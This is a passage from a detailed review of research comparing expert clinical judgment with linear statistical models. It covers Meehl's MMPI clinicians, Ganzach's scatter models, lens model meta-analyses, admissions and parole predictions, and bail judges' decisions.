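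Most of the composite's nonlinear accuracy came from samples A and E. In sample E, the linear and nonlinear parts each contributed about half of the composite's accuracy of .26, and the model of the composite had an accuracy of only .15. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list a separate analysis by Einhorn of the same clinicians on samples B and E. The models were .02 more accurate than the clinicians in sample B and .05 less accurate in sample E, much as Goldberg found.

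In sample A, the composite was considerably more accurate than Goldberg's formula, and even the typical clinician was slightly more accurate. Clinicians can therefore beat a good formula on a particular group of patients, although Goldberg's analysis offered no way to predict which group.

The smallest samples provide the weakest evidence. In sample D, a weighted sum of 11 scales would have a multiple correlation of about .5 with the diagnoses of 42 patients even if the scales were unrelated to the diagnoses, because the equation has so many weights to adjust. Its residuals are also unreliable, so the composite's negative nonlinear accuracy in that sample means little.

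### What the diagnoses measured

The criterion was the diagnosis each patient had received from the hospital or clinic that treated him. Ganzach explains that staff based the diagnosis mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour, and partly on psychological tests. They had access to the MMPI results for 469 of the patients and did not for 300. For the 92 patients in sample A, it is not known whether they had access.

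Hospital staff's access to the test could have made the clinicians look more accurate than they were. If staff read the MMPI as Meehl's clinicians did, the two groups would agree even where both were wrong about the patient. The typical clinician's accuracy was .20 to .43 in the three samples where staff had the results and .15 to .20 in the three where they did not. Linear agreement, G, was also higher where staff had the results, at .50 to .74 compared with .24 to .38. We would expect these differences if staff and Meehl's clinicians had weighted the scales alike, although the patients may have differed in other ways.

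The typical model's gain showed the same split. Weighted by the number of patients, it averaged about .04 where staff had seen the test and about −.02 where they had not. The loss comes entirely from sample E, so it isn't firm evidence that modelling fails when the diagnosis is independent of the test. But the split means that Goldberg's main result rests largely on patients whose diagnoses may have depended partly on the scores the clinicians were reading.

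The clinicians' nonlinear accuracy is harder to dismiss as contamination. Contamination could have produced it if hospital staff had used the same configural rules as the clinicians, but then nonlinear accuracy should have been higher in samples where staff had seen the test. For the composite, it was lower, averaging about .07 in those samples and .17 in samples where staff had not seen the test. Ganzach traced part of the nonlinear accuracy to the spread of scores within groups of related scales.

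All these figures come from one test and a choice between two diagnoses, for patients whom hospitals had already clearly assigned to one or the other. The diagnostic criteria have changed since the 1950s. Even the best weighted sum of the scales explained only 21% of the variance in the diagnoses, compared with about 8% for the typical clinician and 10% for the typical model. Replacing the clinician with the model would raise the share of pairs in which the psychotic patient gets the higher rating from about 66% to 68%.

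## Later searches for configural judgment in the same clinicians

Goldberg's analysis showed that Meehl's 29 clinicians responded to the profiles in a shared, partly valid way that a weighted sum could not express, but it did not identify the rule behind those responses. Researchers searched the same ratings several times for such a rule between 1968 and 2001.

### Three models, then five

In 1968, Wiggins and Hoffman fitted three models to each clinician's ratings. *Linear and Nonlinear Cue Utilization in the Identification of Individual Members* (Dracup, 1975) describes the study. The first model was a weighted sum of the 11 scales. The second, a quadratic model, added the square of each scale and the product of each pair, 66 more terms in all. The third combined 70 "signs", scores or combinations of scores that Goldberg had collected from published research, MMPI experts and clinical folklore.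 Wiggins and Hoffman dropped terms that did not significantly improve the fit, estimated the weights on three of the seven samples of patients, and tested the models on the other four.

Six of the 29 clinicians looked configural because the quadratic model predicted their ratings better than the weighted sum did, and 12 looked configural because the signs did. The differences were small, at most .03 in correlation for the quadratic model and .04 for the signs. For a clinician with a linear fit of .77, a gain of .04 would raise the variance explained from 59% to 66%.

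Wiggins and Hoffman concluded that many of the clinicians used the scores configurally. Dracup doubted that such small differences were statistically significant, and asked how a quadratic model could do worse than a linear one when it contains all the same terms. Overfitting explains how, because Wiggins and Hoffman tested the models on new profiles. Dracup's doubt about significance is the stronger objection, since the larger model would do better for a few of the 29 clinicians by chance. The signs also included single scores, so they could describe a clinician's judgments better even if the clinician did not judge configurally.

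In 1971 Goldberg compared five models that needed far fewer weights than the quadratic one. Two were equations Einhorn had proposed for conjunctive and disjunctive rules. The table shows each model for two equally weighted scores and how it would rank the two patients from the start of this report, one with scores of 60 and 60 and the other with 80 and 40.

| Model | Form with two scores | Patient with the higher rating |
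|---|---|---|
| Linear | X + Y | Neither |
| Conjunctive | X × Y | 60 and 60 |
| Disjunctive | 1 / [(a − X)(a − Y)] | 80 and 40 |
| Logarithmic | log X + log Y | 60 and 60 |
| Exponential | e^(X + Y) | Neither |

Goldberg used the logarithmic and exponential models as controls. Fitting the conjunctive model requires taking logarithms of both the scores and the judgments, and he wanted to know whether one of these steps alone could account for any improvement. The logarithmic model has no interaction between the scores, but it ranks the patients in the same order as the conjunctive model.

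The weighted sum described the clinicians better than either of Einhorn's models, and only the logarithmic model came close. Goldberg also found that the disjunctive model's performance depended on the constant a, which has to be larger than any score. The second patient's rating is a third higher than the first's if a is 100, but only 2% higher if a is 200.

Einhorn's models also replaced the weighted sum instead of adding terms to it. The linear model might therefore still be the best fit for a clinician who mostly added up the scores but gave a little extra weight to the highest. Rorer's simulation also showed that a high linear fit does not mean that the clinicians were adding.

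### One extra term

Written as an equation, Ganzach's scatter model, with S for the spread of a patient's scores, is:

J = a + Σ bᵢXᵢ + cS, where S = √Σ(Zᵢ − Z̄)²

Zᵢ is the patient's standardised score on scale i, and Z̄ is the mean of that patient's standardised scores. Before calculating the spread, Ganzach reversed any scale that correlated negatively with the judgments.

Suppose both tests in the example have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The first patient's standardised scores are 1 and 1, so S is 0. The second patient's are 3 and −1, which lie 2 above and 2 below their mean, so S is √8, or 2.83. The weighted sum is the same for both patients, so the model's rating is .28 points higher for the second patient than for the first if c is .1, and .28 points lower if c is −.1.

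The weight c is positive for a disjunctive clinician, and a researcher can average it across a group. The model adds only this one weight, compared with 66 for the quadratic model, which makes a weak pattern easier to detect. Ganzach thought earlier researchers had missed such patterns partly because their configural models lacked statistical power.

Ganzach first applied several versions of the scatter model to Meehl's data in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) and found that they fitted the ratings better than a weighted sum. Ganzach later called the improvement "rather minimal" in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (2000).

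In 1997 Ganzach asked whether the pattern was stronger in experienced clinicians. Clinical training at the time focused much more on illness than on normal functioning, so he expected experience to increase the extra weight clinicians gave to the most pathological scores.

| | Staff psychologists | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clinicians | 13 | 16 |
| Average coefficient for spread | .162 | .105 |
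| Clinicians with a significant coefficient | 13 | 12 |
| Average accuracy | .285 | .281 |

The staff psychologists were more disjunctive than the trainees, as he had predicted, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Previous analyses of these data had found no systematic difference between the two groups. The 1995 article had already found the disjunctive pattern in the same ratings, so the new result was the difference by experience, although the staff and trainees may also have differed in where and when they trained.

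### Why such a consistent pattern changes so little

The spread term added about .01 to an average R² of .58, which raises the correlation between the model and the ratings by less than .01. With 861 ratings from each clinician, even a gain this small is easy to detect. For a typical clinician, it gives a t statistic of about 4.5, which would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

Whether a clinician was on the staff or in training explained 36% of the variance in the coefficients. This is compatible with the gain of one percentage point, which refers to variance among a single clinician's ratings rather than between clinicians. The staff could have clearly larger coefficients than the trainees even though all of them were small. If the variance explained grows with the square of the coefficient, the spread term added about 1.5 percentage points for the staff and 0.6 for the trainees.

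Ganzach explained the equal accuracy of staff and trainees by the weakness of the cues. When cues predict a criterion weakly, the way a judge combines them has little effect on accuracy. With the 11 scales held constant, the spread correlated at about .10 with a typical clinician's ratings and .045 with the diagnoses, so it contributed about .10 × .045, or less than .005, to the clinician's accuracy. The staff relied on the spread more than the trainees did, but this would have made them only about .002 more accurate. We would therefore expect equal accuracy whether the spread was slightly helpful or useless.

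The ordinary linear weights mattered much more. In the 2000 study, Ganzach grouped the scales into neurotic, psychotic and defensive scales. High neurotic scores should count against a diagnosis of psychosis when the other scores are held constant. Twenty of the 29 clinicians used them this way, but six counted them in favour of psychosis. Across all 29, the weight on the neurotic scales correlated at −.92 with accuracy. Staff and trainees had very similar linear weights, which helps explain why the more experienced staff were no more accurate than the trainees.

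### Whether the pattern was valid

Ganzach's 1997 article also tested whether spread predicted the diagnoses. The coefficient was positive but not significant, and spread added only .002 to an R² of .21. He estimated the power to detect such an effect at under 10%. A standard calculation at the 5% significance level gives about 30%, which is still too low for a null result to show that the clinicians were wrong.

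He also gave a reason to regard the pattern as a bias. Clinicians are unlikely to have learned from experience a relationship that a statistical analysis of 861 patients cannot detect. Dracup's experiments give this some support. People learned to classify cases into two groups from two scores, and the best rule was nonlinear when the correlation between the scores differed between the groups. They seemed to use a nonlinear rule when the difference was large, but did not notice moderate differences. However, clinicians can also learn a rule from how their profession defines an illness, without detecting it in their own cases.

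In his 1998 article, Ganzach gave a reason to expect a valid rule of this kind. Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a patient with a manic symptom qualified even without paranoid or schizophrenic ones. One very high psychotic score could therefore be a better sign of psychosis than several moderate scores with the same average. The same could be true of neurotic scores and neurosis.

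He therefore calculated the spread separately for five psychotic scales and four neurotic ones. The table shows how each spread correlates with the part of the diagnoses that a linear model using the five scales in Goldberg's formula failed to predict. A positive correlation means that a larger spread points to psychosis, and a negative one means that it points to neurosis.

| Patients | Psychotic spread | Neurotic spread |
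|---|---|---|
| 402 patients from another data set | .17 | −.04 |
| Meehl's 861 patients | .14 | −.07 |
| 300 whose hospital staff had not seen the MMPI | .12 | −.16 |
| 469 whose hospital staff had seen it | .12 | .00 |
| 92 for whom this is unknown | .29 | −.09 |

The last three rows divide up Meehl's 861 patients. The psychotic spread predicted the diagnoses equally well whether or not hospital staff had seen the test, and the neurotic spread predicted them only when staff had not seen it. The result therefore cannot be due to staff reading the MMPI the same way Meehl's clinicians did.

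Adding both spreads also improved prediction on new patients. When Ganzach fitted the models to the 402 patients and tested them on Meehl's 861, the correlation with the diagnoses rose from .44 to .46. With the samples swapped, it rose from .41 to .45. Researchers had tried for decades to beat Goldberg's formula with configural rules. In 1971, Goldberg had tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used. Only one correlated significantly with the variation in the diagnoses that a linear model left unexplained, compared with about three expected by chance.

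The 1997 and 1998 results are compatible because they concern different measures of spread. A large spread among the psychotic scales points to psychosis, and a large spread among the neurotic scales points to neurosis, so the two partly cancel when a researcher combines all the scales into one measure. Ganzach reports that the single measure improved predictions of the clinicians' ratings but not of the diagnoses. The clinicians therefore seem to have been partly justified in giving extra weight to the highest scores within each group of scales, but there is no good evidence that they were justified in doing so across the whole profile.

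The gain on new patients may be partly linear, however. Goldberg's formula uses only five scales, while the two spreads draw on nine, including five that the formula omits, so the spreads could have added linear information from those five. A weighted sum of all 11 scales also correlated at .46 with the diagnoses of Meehl's patients, although being fitted to those patients gave it an advantage. A cleaner test would add the spreads to all 11 scales and then predict the diagnoses of new patients.

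The 92 patients in the last row are sample A, where the typical clinician was slightly more accurate than Goldberg's formula. The psychotic spread was unusually informative in this group, which may partly explain this. With so few patients, though, the correlation of .29 could easily be off by .2 in either direction.

Clinicians who relied more on the psychotic spread also had higher nonlinear accuracy (r = .57), and the weights on the two spreads together correlated .62 with nonlinear accuracy. These correlations suggest that the spreads account for much of the difference between clinicians in nonlinear accuracy. They are not independent evidence that the rule was valid, because all the clinicians rated the same patients. If the spread predicted those patients' diagnoses, any clinician who used it in the right direction would tend to be more accurate.

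### What the clinicians had in common

*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (2001) presents a method for estimating "communal nonlinearity", the systematic nonlinearity that judges share, without first guessing the rule. It compares the predictive accuracy of this shared nonlinearity with that of the linear part of their judgments.

Goldberg's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this shared part. Within the seven samples, the average linear fit was about .82 for a typical clinician and .92 for the composite. A shared nonlinear response must have accounted for roughly 9% of the variance in a single clinician's ratings to keep the composite's fit this far below 1 after averaging. This estimate allows for the similarity of the clinicians' linear models.

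That is much more than the one percentage point the single spread term added. The separate psychotic and neurotic spreads fitted the ratings better than the single term, but the shared response may also include patterns that neither version describes. Part of it may reflect the bell curve Meehl imposed on the ratings.

### Configural weights or curved scales

Curvilinear use of single scales, without any interaction, could also produce an effect of spread. With two standardised scales, the square of the spread is:

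S² = ½Z₁² + ½Z₂² − Z₁Z₂

The first two terms are curves for single scales, and only the last is an interaction.

One way to separate the explanations would be to add a curve for each scale to the model and then test whether spread still improves the fit. Another would be to check whether a rise in the Schizophrenia score from 70 to 80 changes the clinician's judgment more when the other psychotic scores are low. It would for a disjunctive clinician, but not for one who merely responds to each scale along a curve.

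Ganzach instead argued, following Birnbaum, that it is more parsimonious to assume the same subjective scales in every situation. This argument is strong when the same people judge the same cues in several tasks, as in Birnbaum's experiments with buyers and sellers. It is weaker here because Meehl's clinicians did only one task. Explaining the effect of experience with curved scales requires assuming that the staff's scales were more sharply curved than the trainees'. But the configural explanation also requires assuming that the two groups differed, with the staff giving more extra weight to the highest scores.

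The separate results for psychotic and neurotic scales also do not settle whether the clinicians' judgments were configural. A clinician might give disproportionate weight to any extreme score, so that a very high psychotic score would be strong evidence of psychosis and a very high neurotic score strong evidence of neurosis. Ganzach's analyses are therefore better evidence of a consistent nonlinear pattern than of a configural one.

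### Social workers and the opposite pattern

The clinicians gave extra weight to the worst information, but this does not seem to be a general habit of experts. The expert social workers in Ganzach's 1994 study of child abuse cases gave more weight than laypeople to favourable information. If a father's attitude to the child was adequate and the mother's was poor, the experts gave relatively more weight to the father's.

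Ganzach attributed the difference to what each profession teaches. In both studies, experts and the comparison group had similar linear weights and differed mainly in the extra weight they gave to scores at one end of the profile. But one study compared psychologists with trainees, who had already absorbed some of the profession's theories, while the other compared social workers with laypeople.

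Another possible explanation is that psychologists and social workers worry about different mistakes. A psychologist may think it worse to miss a severe illness than to suspect one wrongly, and so give most weight to the most alarming score. A social worker may worry more about intervening in a family unnecessarily. Ganzach had evidence against this explanation, because the social workers also judged how likely a child was to be at risk of abuse. Missing a real danger should seem especially serious in that task, yet they again gave more weight to favourable information than laypeople did.

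## Whether the part a linear model leaves out is accurate, across fields

Meehl's clinicians saw only a patient's 11 test scores, but most experts see more than a researcher records. When such an expert is right and a weighted sum of the recorded facts is wrong, the expert may have read those facts configurally, or may have known something the researcher didn't record.

### An admissions committee

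In spring 1969, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 of the department's graduate students on a scale from 1 (left in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes used these ratings to check the committee that had admitted the students, comparing it with weighted sums of three facts from each application: a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.

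| Predictor | Correlation with the later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | .19 |
| Linear model of the committee | .25 |
| Random weights with the right signs (average) | .39 |
| Regression weights, tested on new students | .38 |
| Equal weights | .48 |

The committee seems to have lost some accuracy by departing from its own weighted sum, and much more by using the weights it did. Equal weights were more accurate than even weights fitted to the students' actual ratings. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per weight to outperform equal weights on new cases, and half of this sample provided about 18 per weight.

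The committee's correlation of .19 is imprecise, however. It comes from only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes the figure for equal weights. The committee had also chosen everyone in the sample, so its ratings probably varied less among these students than among all the applicants, which lowers the correlation.

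Dawes also tested whether the committee saw promise that didn't show in the numbers. A cut-off based on the numbers would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, and none that it accepted. According to *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), he told his colleagues the following year that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly passed on any below it who seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. It is unknown whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

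### Seeing the signs and combining them

Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then incurable, separated the skill of assessing individual features from the skill of combining them, which an admissions rating mixes together. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, coded nine features they considered relevant, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A regression formula using the nine coded features did predict survival, but only modestly.

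The pathologists could therefore see signs that mattered, but their overall ratings didn't make use of them. They didn't lack information, because they had the whole slide in front of them when they gave the overall rating. Inconsistency can't explain the result either, because a linear model of a judge removes inconsistency, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list the models of these pathologists as .01 less accurate than the pathologists themselves, whose accuracy was about zero. The weights implied by the ratings had essentially no relation to survival, and the part of the judgments that the weighted sum left out didn't make up for that.

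A severity rating differs somewhat from a forecast of survival, though. A pathologist may have been rating how advanced the disease looked, and might have answered differently if asked how many months the patient would live.

Seeing features can also be hard to separate from combining them. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that an overall impression of a slide could count either as an input to a formula or as a way of combining inputs. If the pathologists' view of some features affected how they coded others, as seems to have happened with Norman's radiologists, the codes may have brought some configural judgment into the formula.

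### Averages over hundreds of tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) compiles the components of the lens model equation from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks or experimental conditions and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, from 2008, has 249 conditions from 86 papers.) The table shows the averages.

| | All | Novices | Some training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
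| Number of conditions | 259 | 200 | 29 | 27 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .55 | .56 | .59 | .49 |
| Linear agreement (G) | .81 | .83 | .84 | .68 |
| Linear predictability of the criterion (R_e) | .79 | .81 | .72 | .74 |
| Linear fit (R_s) | .80 | .79 | .85 | .83 |
| Nonlinear accuracy (C) | .05 | .03 | .09 | .17 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model | .64 | .67 | .61 | .51 |
| Model's gain over the judge | .09 | .11 | .05 | .01 |

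The overall average for C is a poor estimate of C for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero when an experimental paper gave no value for C. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments, and in many of these the criterion had no nonlinear part for judges to predict.

For experts, C averaged .17. Putting the experts' averages into the lens model equation gives a rough estimate that their departures from a weighted sum reduced their accuracy by about .09 and restored about .06. For novices, the figures are .14 and .01. Meehl's clinicians, who lost .07 and regained .05, resemble the experts. These figures suggest that, for experts, Dawes and colleagues overstated the case in 1993 when they wrote that the part of a judgment a linear model misses is consistently unrelated to accuracy.

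It is less clear that the experts' .17 reflects configural judgment. C averaged .03 when the researcher supplied the cues and .13 when the judges had to find or infer them. Karelaia and Hogarth interpret this difference as a sign that judges were using information missing from the researcher's equations. If a doctor takes a patient's paleness into account, and paleness predicts the illness but isn't among the recorded cues, C will be positive even when the doctor only adds up the cues.

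Kaufmann and Wittmann analysed a narrower set of 52 tasks from 35 studies. They left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, because professionals rarely get such feedback. Models were .07 more accurate than judges on average, .03 more accurate than experts and .12 more accurate than novices. They count 42 of the 52 tasks as successes for the models, but the gains they list are positive for 35 tasks, zero to two decimal places for six and negative for 11.

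Clinicians and students who estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests were .14 to .19 more accurate than linear models of their judgments. At the other extreme, models of eight students who guessed people's attitudes from interviews were supposedly .73 more accurate than the students. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the students' accuracy as .23, so the models' accuracy would have had to be .96, which is almost perfect and hard to believe.

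The difference between experts and novices is also uncertain. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the average gain rose to .23, and it was slightly larger for experts (.22) than for novices (.17). The corrected figures estimate the gain with error-free measurements, which people who use these models in practice don't have.

### When a model should beat the judge

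In 1981 the economist Colin Camerer set out general conditions under which bootstrapping should work. Solving the earlier condition for C shows how they fit together. The model is more accurate than the judge if C is below:

G × R_e / √(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s))

The table gives this break-even value when G is .7.

| | R_s = .7 | R_s = .9 |
|---|---|---|
| R_e = .5 | .17 | .09 |
| R_e = .9 | .61 | .33 |

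The more predictable the criterion and the less linear the judge, the higher C must be for the judge to match the model. Karelaia and Hogarth's average expert would need a C of about .23, not far above the actual .17. Their average novice would need .39, but the actual value is .03.

Karelaia and Hogarth found, as Camerer had, that models' gain in accuracy over judges was largest when the criterion was predictable and the judge was not. They also found larger gains when C was small. These results are less informative than they seem, because the gain is calculated from the same quantities and the results largely follow from the algebra.

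They also found that models gain less over experts, and suggest that experts may use nonlinear knowledge that a linear model can't capture. But the effect remained when they held C constant, so such knowledge can't easily explain it. The gain may instead be smaller because the experts' weights were worse, with an average G of .68, and applying poor weights more consistently doesn't help much.

### Loan officers and skewed ratios

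Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge, from five financial ratios, which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the companies correctly and their models classified 72% correctly. Of the officers, 77% did better than their own models. The officers seemed to know something that a weighted sum could not express.

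Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were very skewed, with a few extreme values that had too much influence on a linear fit. After he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled. Rescaling each ratio adds no interaction between ratios, so much of the officers' apparent advantage came from using single ratios in a curvilinear way. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the companies correctly, which was better than either the officers or their models.

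Direct comparisons of linear and nonlinear models give little support to complex rules. In *The Psychometric Beauty of Expert Models*, Kaufmann (2010) evaluated both kinds for each of 95 medical judges. A linear model worked best for 47 judges and a nonlinear one for seven, and neither improved accuracy for the other 41. On average, before correction for measurement error, the linear models improved accuracy by .01 and the nonlinear ones reduced it by .27.

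Kaufmann built the models from the components of the lens model equation. If the nonlinear models used only the part of the judgment that a weighted sum leaves out, they discarded the part that usually accounts for most of the accuracy. Their failure would then be weak evidence about whether adding a few interactions to a linear model would help.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviews 136 studies that compared people with formulas or other mechanical rules. Configural formulas had a larger advantage over people than other formulas did, but almost all of the difference came from a single study by Goldberg, who had tried an extremely large number of rules for reading the MMPI. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points in the proportion of correct predictions.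 In most of these fields, then, experts had little to gain from combining the recorded cues configurally.

### Different reasoning, similar accuracy

In 1991 Camerer and the psychologist Eric Johnson described a "process-performance paradox". Experts look for different information than novices do, use what they find to decide what to look for next, and use more configural rules. Yet they often predict little better than novices, and worse than simple formulas.

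The averages in Karelaia and Hogarth's data fit this description. The experts had much higher nonlinear accuracy than the novices but were no more accurate overall. However, the two groups mostly faced different tasks, and the experts' criteria were somewhat harder to predict. When Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for predictability and for C, experts were more consistent than novices but still not significantly more accurate. Grove and Meehl likewise found that experience and professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with formulas.

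Only one study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection gave experts and novices the same tasks, which were forecasting temperature and rainfall. It had two experts and two novices, far too few to settle how the two groups compare.

One explanation is that experts learn real differences between cases but have little chance to learn how much each difference matters. A parole interviewer may become good at noticing hostility without ever finding out how much it raises the risk of a new offence. In a study that Dawes and colleagues describe, interviewers who also had the prisoners' records rated each prisoner's prospects and dangerousness. None of the ratings correlated above .06 with whether a released prisoner failed on parole within a year. A formula using the type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22.

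### Broken legs

The strongest reply on behalf of experts is that they can use rare but decisive facts that a formula leaves out. In an example of Meehl's, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Psychologists now call such a fact a broken-leg cue.

The statistics used to compare judges with models can easily miss the value of these cues. Suppose a fact turns up in one case out of 100 and changes the chance of some outcome from 50% to zero. For the person concerned, that fact matters more than everything in the formula, but it explains only about 1% of the variance in the outcome. An expert could therefore be right about every such case and still have a low C.

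But experts also have to recognise which exceptions are real. If a prediction is yes or no, overriding a formula helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Suppose a formula is right 70% of the time, and in 100 cases an expert finds the one real broken leg but also overrides the formula in four ordinary cases. The expert gains one correct answer from the broken leg and loses 1.6, on average, from the other four overrides.

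Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen tested this in 1986 with baseball awards. They told people, correctly, that of two candidates, the one whose team finished higher in the standings had won the award 70% of the time. Applying that rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often, even though some of them may have remembered who won. Goldberg had earlier found that clinicians also did worse than a simple MMPI rule when he gave them the rule and let them depart from it.

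Experts often fail to beat a formula even when they have more information than it uses. In most of Grove and Meehl's 136 studies, the clinicians had everything the formula used and more. Across all 136, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from a test score, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation using only the test score and the school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

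Extra information sometimes helps. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a doctor who had examined intensive-care patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and chronic illness. This comparison can't show that the doctor combined information better, because the doctor had more of it. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did.

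### Adding a person to a formula

An organisation can average an expert's prediction with a formula's instead of letting the expert override the formula. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tried this in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either the manager or the model alone. On average it explained 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from about 56% to 65%.

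The lens model equation gives a way to judge how unusual this is. Adding what a linear model misses in the judgments to the best weighted sum of the cues explains an extra share of the criterion's variance equal to:

C² × (1 − R_e²)

This is about 1.3 percentage points for Karelaia and Hogarth's average expert and about 0.5 for Meehl's typical clinician. If the models in Blattberg and Hoch's study were the better input and had the best possible weights, the managers would have needed a C of about .45 to add 9 points. The actual C may be lower, because some of the 9-point gain could have come from correcting poor weights.

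Managers probably did so well because they had more information than the models. As Dawes and colleagues point out, Blattberg and Hoch acknowledged that their experts knew things the models did not include, and called this inside information "intuition". The result is good evidence for keeping managers involved when they have such information, but weak evidence that they combined the models' cues better than the models did.

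Economic forecasters' adjustments to their models also often improve accuracy. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared the forecasts of four prominent forecasters, who adjusted their models, with those of three models run without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate overall. They also beat the unadjusted forecasts of the same models more often than not, though both comparisons had important exceptions. One possible reason adjustments help is that a forecaster can know about a strike or a new tax before it appears in the data.

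### Missing cues and missing interactions

Researchers can separate these explanations in two ways. They can give the judge the same cues as the model, as Meehl did, so that any accuracy beyond the weighted sum must come from curves or interactions. Or they can record the facts that experts say they use and add them to the model. If C then falls towards zero, the experts' advantage lay in having those facts. If C stays high, researchers can try curves for single cues, as Goldberg did with the loan officers' ratios, and then interactions. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding even subjective impressions, such as how much an interviewer liked someone, to find out whether they predict anything.

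A broken leg is both a missing cue and a missing interaction. Suppose that half of a group of professors love films and have a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given night, while the rest have a 30% chance. A rare broken leg reduces both chances to zero. Its effect is configural because it takes 90 points from a film lover and 30 from any other professor. A weighted sum can only subtract the same amount from both, and the best amount is 60 points. It then predicts 30% for a film lover with a broken leg and −30% for another professor with one. A negative chance is impossible, but together these predictions are much closer to the truth than 90% and 30%. Adding the broken leg to the sum removes 80% of the squared error in these cases, and allowing for the interaction removes the other 20%.

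## Bail judges modelled with simple rules and machine learning

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and often how much money the defendant must put up to be released. Courts make many such decisions and record them, so researchers can study experts at work as well as their ratings of invented cases. Real cases are harder to analyse because their facts are correlated with one another and the judge has usually heard other people's recommendations first.

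### Bail judges on paper and in court

Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, studied San Diego judges in two ways. In the first study, a student gave each of 18 judges eight invented robbery cases and asked what bail they would set. The cases varied in the defendant's criminal record and ties to the area, and in the amounts the prosecutor and defence lawyer recommended. Together, the judges saw each of the 36 combinations four times.

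Weak local ties raised the average bail by about $1,100, and a criminal record by about $600. When the prosecutor recommended about $6,250 instead of $1,600, bail rose by about $1,000. The defence lawyer's recommendation had no clear effect, and none of the interactions was significant.

This is weak evidence that the judges didn't use the cues configurally. The 18 judges made only 144 decisions between them, hardly more than each of Slovic's brokers made alone. About 60% of the variation was error, which included differences between judges. If some judges had used a configural rule and others the opposite one, their effects would also have cancelled out in the averages.

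Observers then recorded 106 real hearings before five of these judges, and the cues mattered in a different order.

| Cue | Invented cases | Real hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Local ties | Strongest effect | No effect beyond the lawyers' recommendations |
| Criminal record | Weaker effect | No effect beyond the lawyers' recommendations |
| Prosecutor's recommendation | Moderate effect | By far the strongest effect |
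| Defence lawyer's recommendation | No clear effect | Weaker effect |
| Severity of the crime | Same in every case | Slight effect when murders are left out |

A weighted sum of the five cues accounted for 79.9% of the variance in actual bail. Adding the product of each pair raised this to 83.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. Without the four murder cases, where bail was extremely high, the figures were 94.3% and 95.6%. The second gain was statistically significant and accounted for nearly a quarter of the variance the weighted sum had left unexplained. Both significant products involved the defence lawyer's recommendation. Ebbesen and Konecni suggested that judges ignore a low figure from the defence, which is routine, but take notice of a high one.

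That could also be a curvilinear use of one cue. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer tend to recommend higher bail in the same cases, so the product of their recommendations behaves much like the square of either one. The model included products but no squares, so it couldn't separate the two explanations.

The best cue to the judges' decisions was the prosecutors' recommendations, which are themselves judgments, and this may be the more important finding. These recommendations depended on the severity of the crime and on how severity combined with local ties. For four of the five types of crime that allowed a comparison, prosecutors asked for more bail when the accused had strong or moderate ties than when the ties were weak. For the least serious type, they asked for less. This would be a crossover interaction, but only 22 defendants had weak ties, and two of the five types had just two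 such defendants each. If the pattern is real, a linear model could fit a bail judge's decisions almost perfectly because the prosecutor had already combined the cues configurally.

The judges may have relied more on local ties in the invented cases because they knew that someone was studying them, and basing bail on local ties was a well-regarded policy at the time. The range of values doesn't explain the difference, because Ebbesen and Konecni found the same reliance on prosecutors in 63 real cases that matched the invented ones. But a correlation can't prove that the judges followed the prosecutors, since both may have responded to details that the observers didn't record. In a later review, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, concluded that decision makers in criminal justice often follow simple policies that differ from the ones they believe they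 follow.

### Rules that stop at the first bad sign

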